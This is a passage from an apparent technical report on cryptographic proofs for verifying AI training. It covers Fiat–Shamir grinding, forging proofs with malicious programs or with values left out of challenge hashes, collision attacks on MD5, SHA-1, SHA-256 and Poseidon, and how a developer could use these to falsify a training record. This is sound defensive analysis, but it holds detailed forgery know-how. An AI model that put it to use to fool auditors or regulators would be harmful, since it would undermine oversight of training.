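| Pairings with a trusted setup | Groth16 | Related problems on curves with pairings are hard, and someone destroyed the setup secret | The prover, or whoever holds the secret, can prove false statements |
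| Hashes alone | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The hash function resists collisions and behaves like a random oracle | The prover may change committed values or steer the checks |

Liao and colleagues also use a hash function to generate the verifier's challenges, so the prover can produce a proof without interacting with the verifier. The system's security therefore depends on the hash function behaving like a random oracle, as well as on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

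## When a hash replaces the verifier's random challenges

The proof systems in the previous section rely on challenges that the prover cannot foresee. In practice, the prover usually computes these challenges itself with the Fiat–Shamir transform, proposed in 1986, which replaces each of the verifier's random challenges with a hash of the conversation so far. Anyone can later check the proof without having taken part.

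Cryptographers can usually prove that replacing the verifier's random challenges with a hash is secure if the hash function is a random oracle and the hash covers every value that matters. Both conditions have failed. In 2025, three researchers got a standard type of proof system to accept proofs of false statements, using a method that works for any hash function. Programmers have also left values that matter out of the hash in dozens of implementations.

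### Why the challenge has to come last

The earlier sum-check example, in which the values of g(x, y) = x + 2y + 3xy add up to 9, shows why the order of messages matters. Suppose the prover claims 10, and all arithmetic is modulo 97. Its first message must be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The true line, 5X + 2, fails this test, so the prover must send a different one. The two lines agree at no more than one of the 97 points, so a random challenge will almost certainly leave the prover with another false claim to prove.

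But if the prover knows in advance that the verifier will pick 4, it can send 58 − 9X. The values at 0 and 1 are 58 and 49, which add up to 107, or 10 modulo 97. The value at 4 is 22, the same as on the true line. Every later claim is then true, so the remaining checks succeed and the verifier accepts the false total.

A live verifier prevents this by picking the point only after it receives the line. Both parties must therefore be online for every round, and the exchange convinces only the verifier. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares the verifier to a professor who grades ten randomly drawn homework problems out of a hundred in front of an auditorium. The audience cannot rule out that the student bribed the professor to draw particular numbers.

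### How hashing imitates the order

With the Fiat–Shamir transform, an honest prover does the following:

1. It hashes the statement (the polynomial g, or a commitment to it, and the claimed total of 9) together with its first message, 5X + 2. It converts the digest into a number from 0 to 96, which is the first challenge.
2. It computes its second message for that challenge. If the challenge is 4, the message is 14Y + 4.
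3. It hashes everything so far, including the second message, to get the second challenge.
4. It publishes the statement and its messages. The verifier recomputes both hashes and then carries out the usual checks.

The hash derives the challenge from the message, so the prover cannot know the challenge before fixing the message. If the prover then changes the message to suit the challenge, the hash produces a new challenge that has no useful relation to the old one.

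### Grinding

A dishonest prover can still discard an unlucky attempt and start again, which is called grinding. In the example, a false line survives its first challenge with probability 1/97, so the prover needs about 97 attempts. A live verifier would notice the failures, but a prover who computes the hashes privately can discard them without anyone seeing.

Large challenges make grinding impractical. *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, a post on cryptographer Matthew Green's blog Cryptography Engineering, describes a proof in which one 256-bit challenge would let the prover cheat. A prover that computes 2⁵⁰ hashes gets that challenge with probability 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻²⁰⁶. But if challenges come from a field of about 2³¹ elements, a prover using a graphics chip that computes ten billion hashes a second could find a challenge that lets it cheat in under a second. Systems that compute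 in such small fields therefore have to draw their challenges from a larger set.

Proofs with several rounds can lose much more security. Suppose a protocol has ten rounds, and a cheating prover survives each with probability 2⁻²⁰. Against a live verifier, the prover survives all ten with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. When hashes replace the verifier's challenges, the prover can retry the first round until it succeeds, keep that result, and move on to the second. This takes about 10 × 2²⁰ hashes, or ten million, which a laptop can compute in about a second.

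Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, set out the general bound. If a prover can cheat a live verifier with probability at most ε, then after the transform, in the random oracle model, it can cheat with probability at most about

Q^μ · ε

where Q is the number of hashes it computes and μ is the number of challenges. They proved a much better bound for "special-sound" protocols, in which anyone who has enough accepted conversations with different challenges can compute the witness. For these, the probability of convincing the verifier without knowing a witness grows only from κ to (Q + 1) · κ, however many rounds there are.

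This covers many modern proof systems, but not all variants of them. Designers sometimes run several copies of a protocol in parallel to reduce the chance that cheating succeeds. For typical protocols run this way, with at least as many copies as challenges, Attema and colleagues found an attack whose success probability again grows with Q^μ. They also note that most papers that apply the transform to special-sound protocols ignore the loss, so a claim of "128-bit security" may refer to the interactive version rather than the non-interactive one that is used in practice.

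Grinding would severely weaken spot checks of a training record. In the earlier example with 1 percent false steps, 300 random checks miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. That risk may be acceptable when the verifier draws the sample. If a public hash of the commitments selects the steps, the prover can change one random string in the Merkle tree, recompute the root and look at the new sample. After about 20 attempts, it will probably have found a sample with only honest steps. To keep the chance of this below one in a trillion against a prover that can try 2⁸⁰ roots, the verifier would have to check about 8,300 steps.

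The replay protocols described earlier avoid this by selecting steps with a value the prover does not know when it commits. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier's seed protects the choice of steps in this way, but the zero-knowledge proofs about those steps still depend on hashed challenges.

### Proving a false statement with any hash function

David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure in the random oracle model. In the early 2000s, cryptographers built protocols that had such a proof but failed with every real hash function. Few practitioners worried, because these protocols were designed to fail. In a 2023 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the lecturer still told students that nobody knew of a natural protocol that failed this way.

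*How to Prove False Statements*, a 2025 paper by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack on a proof system based on the GKR protocol, named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. GKR treats a program as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover first commits to any secret input. Starting from the claimed output, the protocol then uses sum-check to reduce a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the input.

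A simplified version of the first check shows the problem. Suppose a program outputs two numbers, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier could check them together using a line whose value is the first output at 0 and the second output at 1. It picks a random point r and asks the prover to show that the line is 0 there. If either output is not 0, the line is 0 at no more than one point, so a random r will almost certainly show that the claim is false.

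If the program can compute r itself, it can output r and r − 1, which are never both 0. The line through these outputs is r − X, and its value at r is 0. If r is 4, for example, the outputs are 4 and 3, and the line 4 − X passes the check. As with 58 − 9X, every later claim is true, so the prover can finish the proof honestly.

The attack depends on four premises:

1. The proof system can handle programs complex enough to compute the hash that generates its challenges.
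2. The program can obtain everything that goes into that hash. In the attacked system, this includes a digest of the program, the claimed output and the commitment to the secret input. The program receives its own digest as an input and recomputes the commitment, so its author can write the code before knowing any challenge.
3. For every challenge, some false claim would pass. This is true of nearly all such protocols, which are sound only because the challenge comes after the claim.
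4. The verifier accepts the attacker's program as the one whose output the prover should prove.

None of these premises requires a weakness in the hash function, so switching to a different hash function doesn't prevent the attack. The same is true of the counterexample by Canetti and colleagues. The proof in the random oracle model doesn't cover the attack, because a random oracle has no code to copy and the first premise is therefore false.

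The malicious program can also look harmless. Quanta Magazine describes a homework-grading program that gives every student the correct grade but lets a student "prove" that wrong answers received full marks. Testing the program on any number of assignments would not reveal the problem, so a verifier would have to read the code.

### How serious is it?

The disagreement is mostly about the fourth premise. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but expects no practical attacks from it, because the situations are still "highly contrived". He accepts that it rules out a general proof of security for the transform. Justin Thaler, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Quanta Magazine that people are unlikely to choose a malicious program for a real application, since other programs would probably be more efficient.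 In the near term he was more worried about ordinary programming errors.

Ran Canetti disagreed, arguing that programmers routinely adapt code to different operating systems and that a reviewer could miss a malicious addition in complex code. Eylon Yogev, a cryptographer at Bar-Ilan University, thought the attack could easily be used to steal money.

Schneier's reply is convincing for a short, public program that many people have read, but much weaker for a service that proves whatever program a customer submits, or for a program the verifier is not allowed to see.

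Polyhedra, which sells a version of the attacked system called Expander, quickly released a patch based on a suggestion by the three researchers. A month later, Yogev and Gal Arnon proposed another fix. Both fixes require the program to be less complex than the hash function, so that it cannot contain the hash function's code.

Many applications cannot meet this condition. Recursive proofs, in which one proof shows that the verifier would accept another, are commonly used to combine many proofs into one short proof. Cryptography Engineering points out that the program in a recursive proof must contain the challenge hash, because checking the inner proof means recomputing its challenges. For the same reason, recursive proofs have no security proof in the random oracle model.

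The problem extends beyond GKR. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) considers systems in which a program generates the equations that the prover must satisfy. An attacker who controls that program can again prove false statements if the conversion into equations is flexible enough. This affects variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems that work differently from GKR. Fenzi's repair is to compute the first challenge from the generated equations rather than from the program. He proves that the repaired system is as sound as the same system applied to equations that no program generated, but this does not show that the repaired system is secure with a real hash function.

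### Whether the attack carries over to training

Nobody has published such an attack on a protocol for verifying training, so the comparison of the four premises with the proposed designs rests on reasoning rather than a published result.

The first premise usually holds. A proof about a committed training record normally has to open Merkle commitments within the program being proved, so that program already contains a hash function. This makes it hard to apply the repairs that require the program to be simpler than the hash.

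The fourth premise is more plausible here than in most blockchains, where the program is normally public, because an AI developer chooses its own architecture and update rule and may want to keep both secret. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that existing proofs for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, hide the weights but reveal the entire architecture, and they propose a way to hide the architecture too. This protects the developer's secrets, but it also prevents a verifier who cannot read the program from checking it for malicious code.

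In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the checking program is public, but it reads a secret specification that the developer wrote. If the specification can only combine a short list of standard layers, a developer will struggle to hide a hash computation in it. If it can describe arbitrary operations, the public program becomes an interpreter for a secret one, so reading the public program gives little protection.

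The second premise is the hardest to satisfy. A typical hash-based zkVM commits to a record of the entire execution before the first challenge, so a program computing this commitment would have to hash a record that includes its own hashing. A GKR-based system doesn't present this obstacle to an attacker, because it can commit to the secret input alone. GKR-based proofs of a secret architecture therefore look most exposed, while a zkVM with a public program and a narrow specification format looks much safer. Fenzi's extension is a reason not to rely too heavily on this distinction.

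Training verification has an advantage over blockchains because a regulator or treaty partner can take part in the proof, whereas blockchains need proofs that thousands of strangers can check. After the prover has committed to its inputs, this verifier could send a fresh random number, which the prover would include in the hash for the first challenge. The program could not have computed that challenge from inputs fixed earlier, and the prover could not grind it offline. The prover could still grind later challenges unless their hashes also included fresh numbers. Third parties would have to trust that the verifier did not leak the number in advance. Two governments could reduce this risk by drawing the number together, as described earlier for audit seeds.

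### Values left out of the hash

The transform also fails if the hash omits a value that the verifier later uses, because the prover can then choose that value after seeing the challenge.

To save space, many systems that use sum-check have the prover send only the slope of each line, and the verifier computes the rest from the claimed total. Suppose that in the sum-check example the hash covers the slope but not the total. The prover sends a slope of 6, and the challenge is 4. The line with slope 6 that meets the true line at 4 is 6X − 2. Its values at 0 and 1 are −2 and 4, which add up to 2, so the prover claims a total of 2. The verifier accepts this, although the true total is 9. If the hash had covered the total, changing the total would have changed the challenge.

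Cryptographers call the transform "strong" if the hash includes the public statement and "weak" if it doesn't. They have long known that the weak version is unsafe for some older protocols, but programmers kept using it. In 2022 the security firm Trail of Bits published a group of flaws caused by the weak version under the name Frozen Heart. According to Rekt News' *Default Settings*, they affected three software packages for zero-knowledge proofs: SnarkJS, gnark and Dusk Network's plonk.

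*Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 75 implementations and found 36 vulnerabilities, across 12 proof systems, caused by leaving public information out of the hash. It showed that this omission breaks soundness in four protocols. In two blockchain protocols, an attacker could have created unlimited currency. Forging a proof did not require searching for hash collisions, and often required solving only one linear equation.

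The value omitted from the hash need not be part of the statement. In June 2025, a researcher at the audit firm zkSecurity found that a proof program on the Solana blockchain failed to hash one number supplied by the prover. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that the omission was easy to miss because the number was itself called a challenge, and programmers are used to challenges that come from the verifier. An attacker could have used the flaw to create or destroy tokens by falsifying encrypted fees. Solana's developers disabled the program, and the eventual fix was one line of code. Nobody found any sign that attackers had used the flaw.

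In March 2026, *Unfaithful Claims*, by the security firm OtterSec, reported omissions in six systems, most of them zkVMs. OtterSec demonstrated the problem with a public challenge to prove a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, although no counterexample exists.

| System | What the hash left out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals in its sum-checks | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | Totals used to check that the parts of the computation agree | 24 October 2025 |
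| Cairo-M | The program's public data, including its output | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | Values that start the checks on memory and table lookups | 5 March 2026 |

A related flaw in Triton VM, another zkVM, became public in January 2026. Its verifier sampled randomness incorrectly when testing whether committed data comes from a polynomial of low degree. According to RustSec's *Triton VM Soundness Vulnerability due to Improper Sampling of Randomness* (2026), a prover could forge proofs of arbitrary statements, and protocols that relied on the affected verifier were "completely broken". Triton VM belongs to the hash-based family that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose, so avoiding elliptic curves and trusted setups does not protect against this type of error.

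The hash must include every value and also keep different inputs apart. Singh describes a proof system that filled incomplete blocks with zeros before hashing, so the three numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ produced the same result as the four numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, 0, even though the hash function itself had no flaw.

### Why the error keeps coming back

OtterSec gives several reasons why programmers leave values out of the hash and don't notice the error. Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol, in which the order of messages already fixes every value, and leave the details of hashing to programmers. A zkVM has many components, and the programmers of each may assume that another component hashes a shared value. Hashing also takes time, so programmers have a reason to skip values that seem safe to omit. Ordinary tests do not reveal the error because they run an honest prover, whose proofs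 pass whether or not the hash is complete.

zkSecurity recommends a simple rule: "hash everything the prover sends". Some software enforces it by adding each of the prover's messages to the hash automatically. This would not have been enough for Expander or Binius64, where the verifier received the public inputs separately from the proof. Dao and colleagues built a tool called Decree to help programmers avoid these omissions.

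An audit covers only the version that the auditors read. In June 2026, an AI system built by the proof company Axiom found that stwo-cairo, which secures about $400 million of assets on the Starknet blockchain, left out of its hash the same type of total that Nexus had. Sun (2026) explains in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* that the version outside auditors reviewed in 2025 had included the total. Programmers dropped it when they reorganised the code eleven months later. The AI system confirmed the flaw by forging a proof that the unmodified verifier accepted.

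Only an authorised prover could have exploited the flaw on Starknet, so the assets were never at immediate risk. The same restriction would not protect training verification, because there the authorised prover is the party that the verifier distrusts.

Fixing the flaw by adding a value to the hash also changes the challenges, so the corrected verifier rejects earlier proofs, including honest ones. To find out which were honest, a regulator would have to ask for new proofs, which the developer could produce only if it had kept the necessary weights and data.

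### Affected provers in machine learning

Three of the six systems that OtterSec examined have direct links to machine learning, and Expander's is the closest. Polyhedra's zkPyTorch compiler turns ordinary PyTorch models into programs that Expander can prove. Polyhedra reports a proving time of about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one processor core. Expander has had both types of failure, since the 2025 attack applied to it and its verifier left public inputs out of the hash.

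*Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) extends Jolt to machine learning. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for language models. That system reuses the sum-check and GKR code from Ceno, as acknowledged in Lagrange Labs' *deep prove*.

These links do not show that anyone forged a proof about a model, or that the two derived systems contained the flaws. OtterSec reported on Jolt and Ceno, not on Jolt Atlas or DeepProve, and Jolt's developers had fixed their error four months before *Jolt Atlas* appeared. All three machine-learning systems prove a model's outputs rather than its training, but training proofs use the same components, and more of them, because they must also cover gradients and weight updates.

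### Can an attacker exploit Poseidon's structure?

The failures described so far did not depend on a weakness in any hash function. Poseidon, the hash function designed for use inside proofs, might have such a weakness. Its equations are relatively simple, so an attacker could try to solve them together with the verifier's checks.

Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, tried to forge several types of proof that use the Poseidon hash to generate challenges, including the low-degree test used in hash-based systems. They wrote the forgery as a system of polynomial equations and tried to solve it with Gröbner bases, a general method for such systems. They also explored ways to bias the challenges by retrying. None of the attacks produced a meaningful forgery, even against versions of Poseidon heavily weakened by reducing its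 parameters.

This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they tried, and a cleverer set of equations might be easier to solve. The results also apply only to systems that hash every necessary value and do not let the attacker supply a malicious program. If either condition is not met, an attacker who can exploit the gap can cheat without solving Poseidon's equations.

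## How SHA-256, Poseidon and older hash functions have held up

MD5 and SHA-1, two hash functions that once secured much of the internet, no longer resist collisions. In both cases, at least eight years passed between the first serious weakness and the first full collision. Nobody has published a collision attack on full SHA-256 that is faster than brute force. Nobody has broken Poseidon with its recommended parameters either, but its security is much harder to estimate. The Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind the Ethereum blockchain, paid researchers to attack Poseidon for almost two years and then dropped it from its plans in August 2026.

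### MD5 and SHA-1

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| First serious weakness | 1996 | 2005 |
| First full collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| First chosen-prefix collision | 2007 | 2020 |

In 1996 the cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in the inner function MD5 uses to process each block. The collision required a starting value that MD5 does not use, so most users saw no urgent need to switch. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for full MD5, and an ordinary laptop can now find one in seconds.

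In 2005, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack on SHA-1 that needed about 2⁶⁹ hash computations, compared with 2⁸⁰ for brute force. That was still too many to carry out in practice, but better methods and cheaper chips later made an attack feasible. In 2017, a team from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, which took about 2⁶³ computations to produce.

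An ordinary collision gives the attacker little control, because the two files are identical except for a short stretch of random-looking bytes. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two files and computes a short addition to each so that the digests match. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger did this for MD5 in 2007. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin did it for SHA-1 in 2020, spending about $75,000 to rent graphics chips.

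The makers of Flame, spy software that researchers discovered in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East, used a chosen-prefix collision to forge a certificate. One of Microsoft's licensing services still signed certificates by their MD5 digests. Flame's makers obtained a signature on a harmless certificate whose digest matched that of a second certificate, which allowed its owner to sign software in Microsoft's name. The signature was valid for both, so Flame could spread as a Windows update. Stevens analysed the forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack.

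The case is a warning for training verification because Microsoft was still using MD5 years after the first collisions were found, and because an attacker, probably a state, knew more than had been published.

### What a chosen-prefix collision would do to a training record

Take the earlier example of a developer that prepares a dataset with and without pirated books. With a chosen-prefix collision, it could compute short strings s and s′ for which

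H(clean version ‖ s) = H(pirated version ‖ s′)

For MD5 and SHA-1, the colliding strings are at most a few hundred bytes long, and few people would notice a few hundred meaningless bytes in terabytes of text from the web. The developer could publish the shared digest and later open it to either version of the data. The random string that makes a commitment hiding doesn't prevent this, because the developer chooses it.

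A prover that trained on the pirated version could not show the clean one to a verifier that replays the training, because the replay would produce different weights. It would have to supply the pirated version for the replay and the clean one for a data inspection, and a verifier that saw both would notice the difference. But if the replay check is a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier never sees the batch used in it, so a collision could let the prover use the pirated version in the proof and show the clean one at the inspection without being caught.

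A Merkle tree makes this attack more expensive because each collision replaces only one batch. At the price Leurent and Peyrin paid, replacing 1,000 batches would cost about $75 million, whereas a developer that hashed the whole dataset as one file would need only one collision. The attacker cannot avoid this cost by attacking the levels above the batches, because the inputs there are digests, which the attacker cannot choose freely.

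Checkpoints have less room for random-looking bytes, because many of those bytes would be implausibly large numbers when read as 16-bit weights. A file format may still have places to hide them, so a strict format without comments or unused fields helps protect a checkpoint commitment.

### How far attacks on SHA-256 have come

SHA-256 processes each 512-bit block in 64 steps. Cryptographers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps.

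| Steps | Year | Computation needed for a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2013 | Practical |
| 31 | 2024 | 1.2 hours with 64 processor threads |
| 35 | 2026 | Practical |
| 36 | 2026 | 2^58.1 |
| 38 | 2026 | 2^104.3 |
| 64 (full SHA-256) | none published | 2^128, by brute force |

The 31-step result comes from *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it with practical collisions at 35 steps, and *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the figures for 36 and 38 steps. The newest method needs almost no memory, but it does not give an effective attack on 39 steps of SHA-256.

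In these attacks, the attacker tracks the difference between two messages through the hash function's steps and tries to make it disappear by the end. The attacker can choose messages that make the difference behave as intended for some of the steps. In the remaining steps, its behavior depends on chance, and every additional step makes success less likely.

For this reason, the share of steps covered is a poor measure of how close an attack is. By that measure, an attack on 38 steps is 59 percent of the way to a collision, but going from 36 to 38 steps multiplies the computation required by about 80 trillion. A graphics chip that computes ten billion digests a second would need about a year to compute 2^58.1 digests and about 80 trillion years to compute 2^104.3.

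A large security margin can also disappear quickly. At the beginning of 2005, the longest published collisions for SHA-1 covered about half of its 80 steps, and within months Wang and colleagues had a theoretical attack on all 80. For SHA-256, the record for practical collisions rose by three steps between 2013 and 2024 and by another four in the following two years, largely because researchers automated the search for useful differences.

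None of this lets an attacker break full SHA-256 today. It remains a reasonable choice for a training record, but anyone who expects to add to that record for decades should plan to replace the hash function.

### Why proof systems adopted Poseidon

SHA-256 shifts and combines bits and adds 32-bit numbers, which ordinary processors do very quickly. Proof systems that work with numbers modulo a large prime must first split each 32-bit number into bits and check every bit with an equation. Functions like SHA-2 therefore produce large circuits, but hash functions designed for proof systems are often orders of magnitude slower on ordinary hardware (Sheybani, Gong et al., 2025).

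Poseidon, which its designers first published in 2019, uses the proof system's own arithmetic. A common version works modulo the 31-bit prime 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, known as KoalaBear, and keeps a state of 16 numbers. In each round, it does three things:

1. It adds a fixed constant to each number.
2. It cubes either all 16 numbers (a full round) or only one of them (a partial round).
3. It multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, which mixes the numbers. Cryptographers call this the linear layer.

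The version has eight full rounds, half at the beginning and half at the end, with 20 cheaper partial rounds in between.

The savings are largest in Merkle trees, because a proof that opens one of a million batches has to check 20 hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design for proving training steps uses Poseidon, estimate that these checks take about 1,500 constraints with Poseidon and 150,000 with SHA-256. *Boosting Efficiency and Security in Arithmetization-Oriented Hashing for Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Trevisani, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) describes such trees as widely used in modern proof systems.

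Poseidon's simple equations also help attackers, who can try to solve them. The main defence is that the degree of the equations triples with each round, so it can reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049 after ten rounds. Attackers therefore look for special inputs that keep the degree low for a few rounds, which leaves them fewer rounds to solve. Nobody has found equations for SHA-256 that are nearly as convenient.

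### Reduced-round and partial attacks on Poseidon

In November 2024, the Ethereum Foundation began offering prizes and grants for attacks on Poseidon. Many of the prizes were for a simplified task called CICO (constrained input, constrained output). The attacker must find an input that has some of its numbers fixed at 0 and produces 0 in certain positions of the output. An efficient solution for the full function would help an attacker find preimages.

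*Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* (Khovratovich, 2026) reports that researchers claimed ten prizes in the initiative's 2025 round, while three harder challenges worth $40,000 remained unsolved. In April 2026, researchers solved the CICO problem for a KoalaBear version of Poseidon with six full and six partial rounds, and in May they submitted a solution for eight partial rounds.

*How to Attack Poseidon via Smart Subspace Restriction* (Bhati, Tariq and Ashur, 2026) presents an attack on up to 28 of 31 rounds of a larger KoalaBear version. This is much weaker than a full break. The three missing rounds are full rounds at the beginning, where the function mixes its input most strongly. When the shortened version kept two of the four initial full rounds instead of one, the attack covered only 20 rounds. It also fixed just one input number and one output number. An attacker could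 do the same on the full function by trying about two billion inputs, since a random output number is 0 about once in 2³¹ attempts. The result matters because the method may improve. It also shows that some earlier estimates greatly overstated how hard the equations in such attacks are to solve.

Sanso and Vitto (2026), in *Top Gun*, limit the degree in another way, by imposing extra equations that make the highest-degree terms cancel. They used this to attack shortened versions with two fixed inputs and outputs, and consider the recommended versions intact.

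The most important result concerned Poseidon2, a faster successor from 2023 that uses simpler matrices. In *Skipping Class*, Merz and Rodríguez García (2026) used weaknesses in those matrices to skip rounds, which made the best collision attack of this algebraic type 2¹⁰⁶ times faster against one recommended version. That version still meets its claimed 128 bits of security because its designers had added enough spare rounds. But such a large speedup from one new idea shows how unreliable the earlier estimate was, and the Foundation's programme went back to the original Poseidon.

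The original uses a type of matrix called MDS, which spreads changes as widely as possible. If two states of t numbers differ, the number of differing positions before the matrix plus the number after it is at least t + 1. Khovratovich states that skipping four rounds in this way would require a matrix for which that total can be as low as t. With 16 numbers, the attack needs a total of 16, but an MDS matrix guarantees at least 17, so skipping four rounds this way is impossible. As of May 2026, it was still unknown whether an attacker could skip three rounds.

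In April 2026 someone found two inputs to full-round Poseidon whose outputs agree in three numbers, and received a $32,000 prize for this partial collision. This is weak evidence against Poseidon, because three 31-bit numbers have only 93 bits. By the birthday bound, an attacker can find such a match with about 2^46.5, or 100 trillion, evaluations even for a perfect hash function. A match in four numbers would take about 46,000 times as many, and the prize for finding one was still open in May.

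### A full collision with a chosen matrix

*Midpoint Reset* (Jo, 2026) gives a collision for all 28 rounds of the KoalaBear version, with all 16 output numbers equal. The attack works when the attacker can choose the matrix after the round constants are fixed. It does not apply to an existing matrix.

Jo follows two inputs whose states lie at equal distances on either side of a midpoint. If the midpoint is 0, cubing keeps it there. For example, 5 and −5 become 125 and −125. Adding the round constants moves the midpoint away from 0, and Jo designed the matrix to cancel that movement in every block of two rounds. The matrix is MDS, and it passes the prescribed checks because they don't take the constants into account.

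If a developer could supply its own Poseidon matrix, it might be able to publish a Merkle root that opens to two different sets of weights. A verifier who tested only the matrix would find nothing wrong, so the verifier also has to check how every parameter was chosen, and in what order. The simplest safeguard is a public procedure that generates the matrix and constants together, so that neither the developer nor the verifier can choose them.

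### The origin of the NIST curve seeds

Elliptic curves have a longer history of such suspicions. In 2000 NIST standardised several curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which secures much of the web. The standard describes the curves as "verifiably at random", as the cryptographer Valsorda explains. Each curve's designer hashed a seed with SHA-1 to obtain some of the curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, for which Valsorda offered a bounty.

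The hash lets anyone check that the curve came from the seed, but not how the NSA chose the seed. If the NSA had known of a secret weakness that affects one curve in a billion, it could have tried about a billion seeds and published one that produced a weak curve. This is the same problem as grinding in the Fiat–Shamir transform.

The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had also promoted Dual EC, a standardized random number generator built on two points of an elliptic curve. Anyone who knew the secret relation between the points could predict the generator's output. Documents leaked in 2013 indicated that Dual EC was part of an NSA effort to weaken standards.

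Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explained in October that the seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C programming language, started from the computer's clock. An internal Claude model found this within half an hour. The best earlier account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke phrase, and people had spent years searching for the phrase. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the ten recovered start times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256 came from a run that began on 16 August 1997. The origins of one other seed and of the base points of four curves are still unknown.

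This makes a backdoor much less plausible but does not quite rule one out. The NSA could have run the program repeatedly and kept a result it liked, and a year has more than 30 million seconds at which to start it. Publishing a written procedure with the seeds would have avoided most of the decades-long controversy. The parties to an AI treaty would be no more willing to accept unexplained numbers from each other.

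### Ethereum's return to standard hash functions

On 13 August 2026, the Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that the Foundation was abandoning Poseidon for Ethereum's base layer. Ivezic (2026), in *The Ethereum Foundation Spent Eight Years on a Hash*, notes that the Foundation had paused its collision prize, which had a budget of $992,000, on 1 August. Jo had submitted the full-round collision the day before, but Ivezic attributes the decision to abandon Poseidon to faster proof systems rather than to any attack. He thinks the programme found no break but also failed to produce reliable estimates of how difficult an attack on the full function would be.

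The most important of the faster systems is Flock, which Bünz, Rothblum and Wang published in June 2026. It works over fields built from two elements, 0 and 1. There, addition is XOR on bits and multiplication is AND, so the system does not have to translate SHA-256 into a different kind of arithmetic. On one core of a laptop processor, Flock proves about 42,000 SHA-256 compressions per second, each of which processes one block. Proving a hash takes less than 250 times as long as computing it.

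At that speed, one core could prove about 1,000 openings per second of a Merkle tree with a million batches, assuming two compressions for each of the tree's 20 levels. In August, Setty (2026) reported a faster system that proves 401,000 SHA-256 hashes per second on 12 laptop cores.

Rothblum gives two reasons to prefer standard hash functions. Researchers have studied them far more, and a hash designed for one proof system loses its advantage with another. SHA-256 gives the same digest whichever proof system checks it. This matters for training records because a prover may have committed to its data years before anyone chooses a proof system.

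Flock is a research prototype that its authors do not recommend for production. It proves many copies of one fixed circuit, not arbitrary programs, but a training proof must also cover the arithmetic of the training step. If one system proves the hashes and another proves the arithmetic, a further check must show that both used the same values. New proof systems can also have flaws. OtterSec found values missing from the challenge hash in systems including Binius64, the previous record holder for SHA-256.

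On 24 November, Ethereum Foundation researchers recommended Keccak-256, which Ethereum already uses (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). It differs from the US standard SHA3-256 only in how it pads its input. According to Head Topics' *Ethereum Foundation Selects Keccak-256 Hash Function For Network Security*, the Foundation noted that collision attacks reach 5 of Keccak's 24 rounds and 38 of SHA-256's 64. The comparison is rough, because one round of Keccak does much more than one step of SHA-256. CryptoPotato's *Ethereum Researchers Recommend Keccak-256 as Core Post-Quantum Hash* reports that the team chose Keccak even though SHA-256 runs faster and BLAKE3 is easier to prove. The team also objected that SHA-256 does not by itself behave like the random oracle that some signature schemes require.

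The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues appeared in the same month as Flock, and the hundredfold saving it attributes to Poseidon reflects older proof systems. The team expects a proof of concept to take about three years, so it has time to reconsider the choice of hash function. It could use SHA-256 or Keccak for commitments that must last and limit any use of Poseidon to proofs that the prover can replace.

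### AI models as cryptanalysts

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found for roughly $100,000 each. One weakens HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. The attack reduces the work needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. The model found, developed and checked it in about 60 hours.

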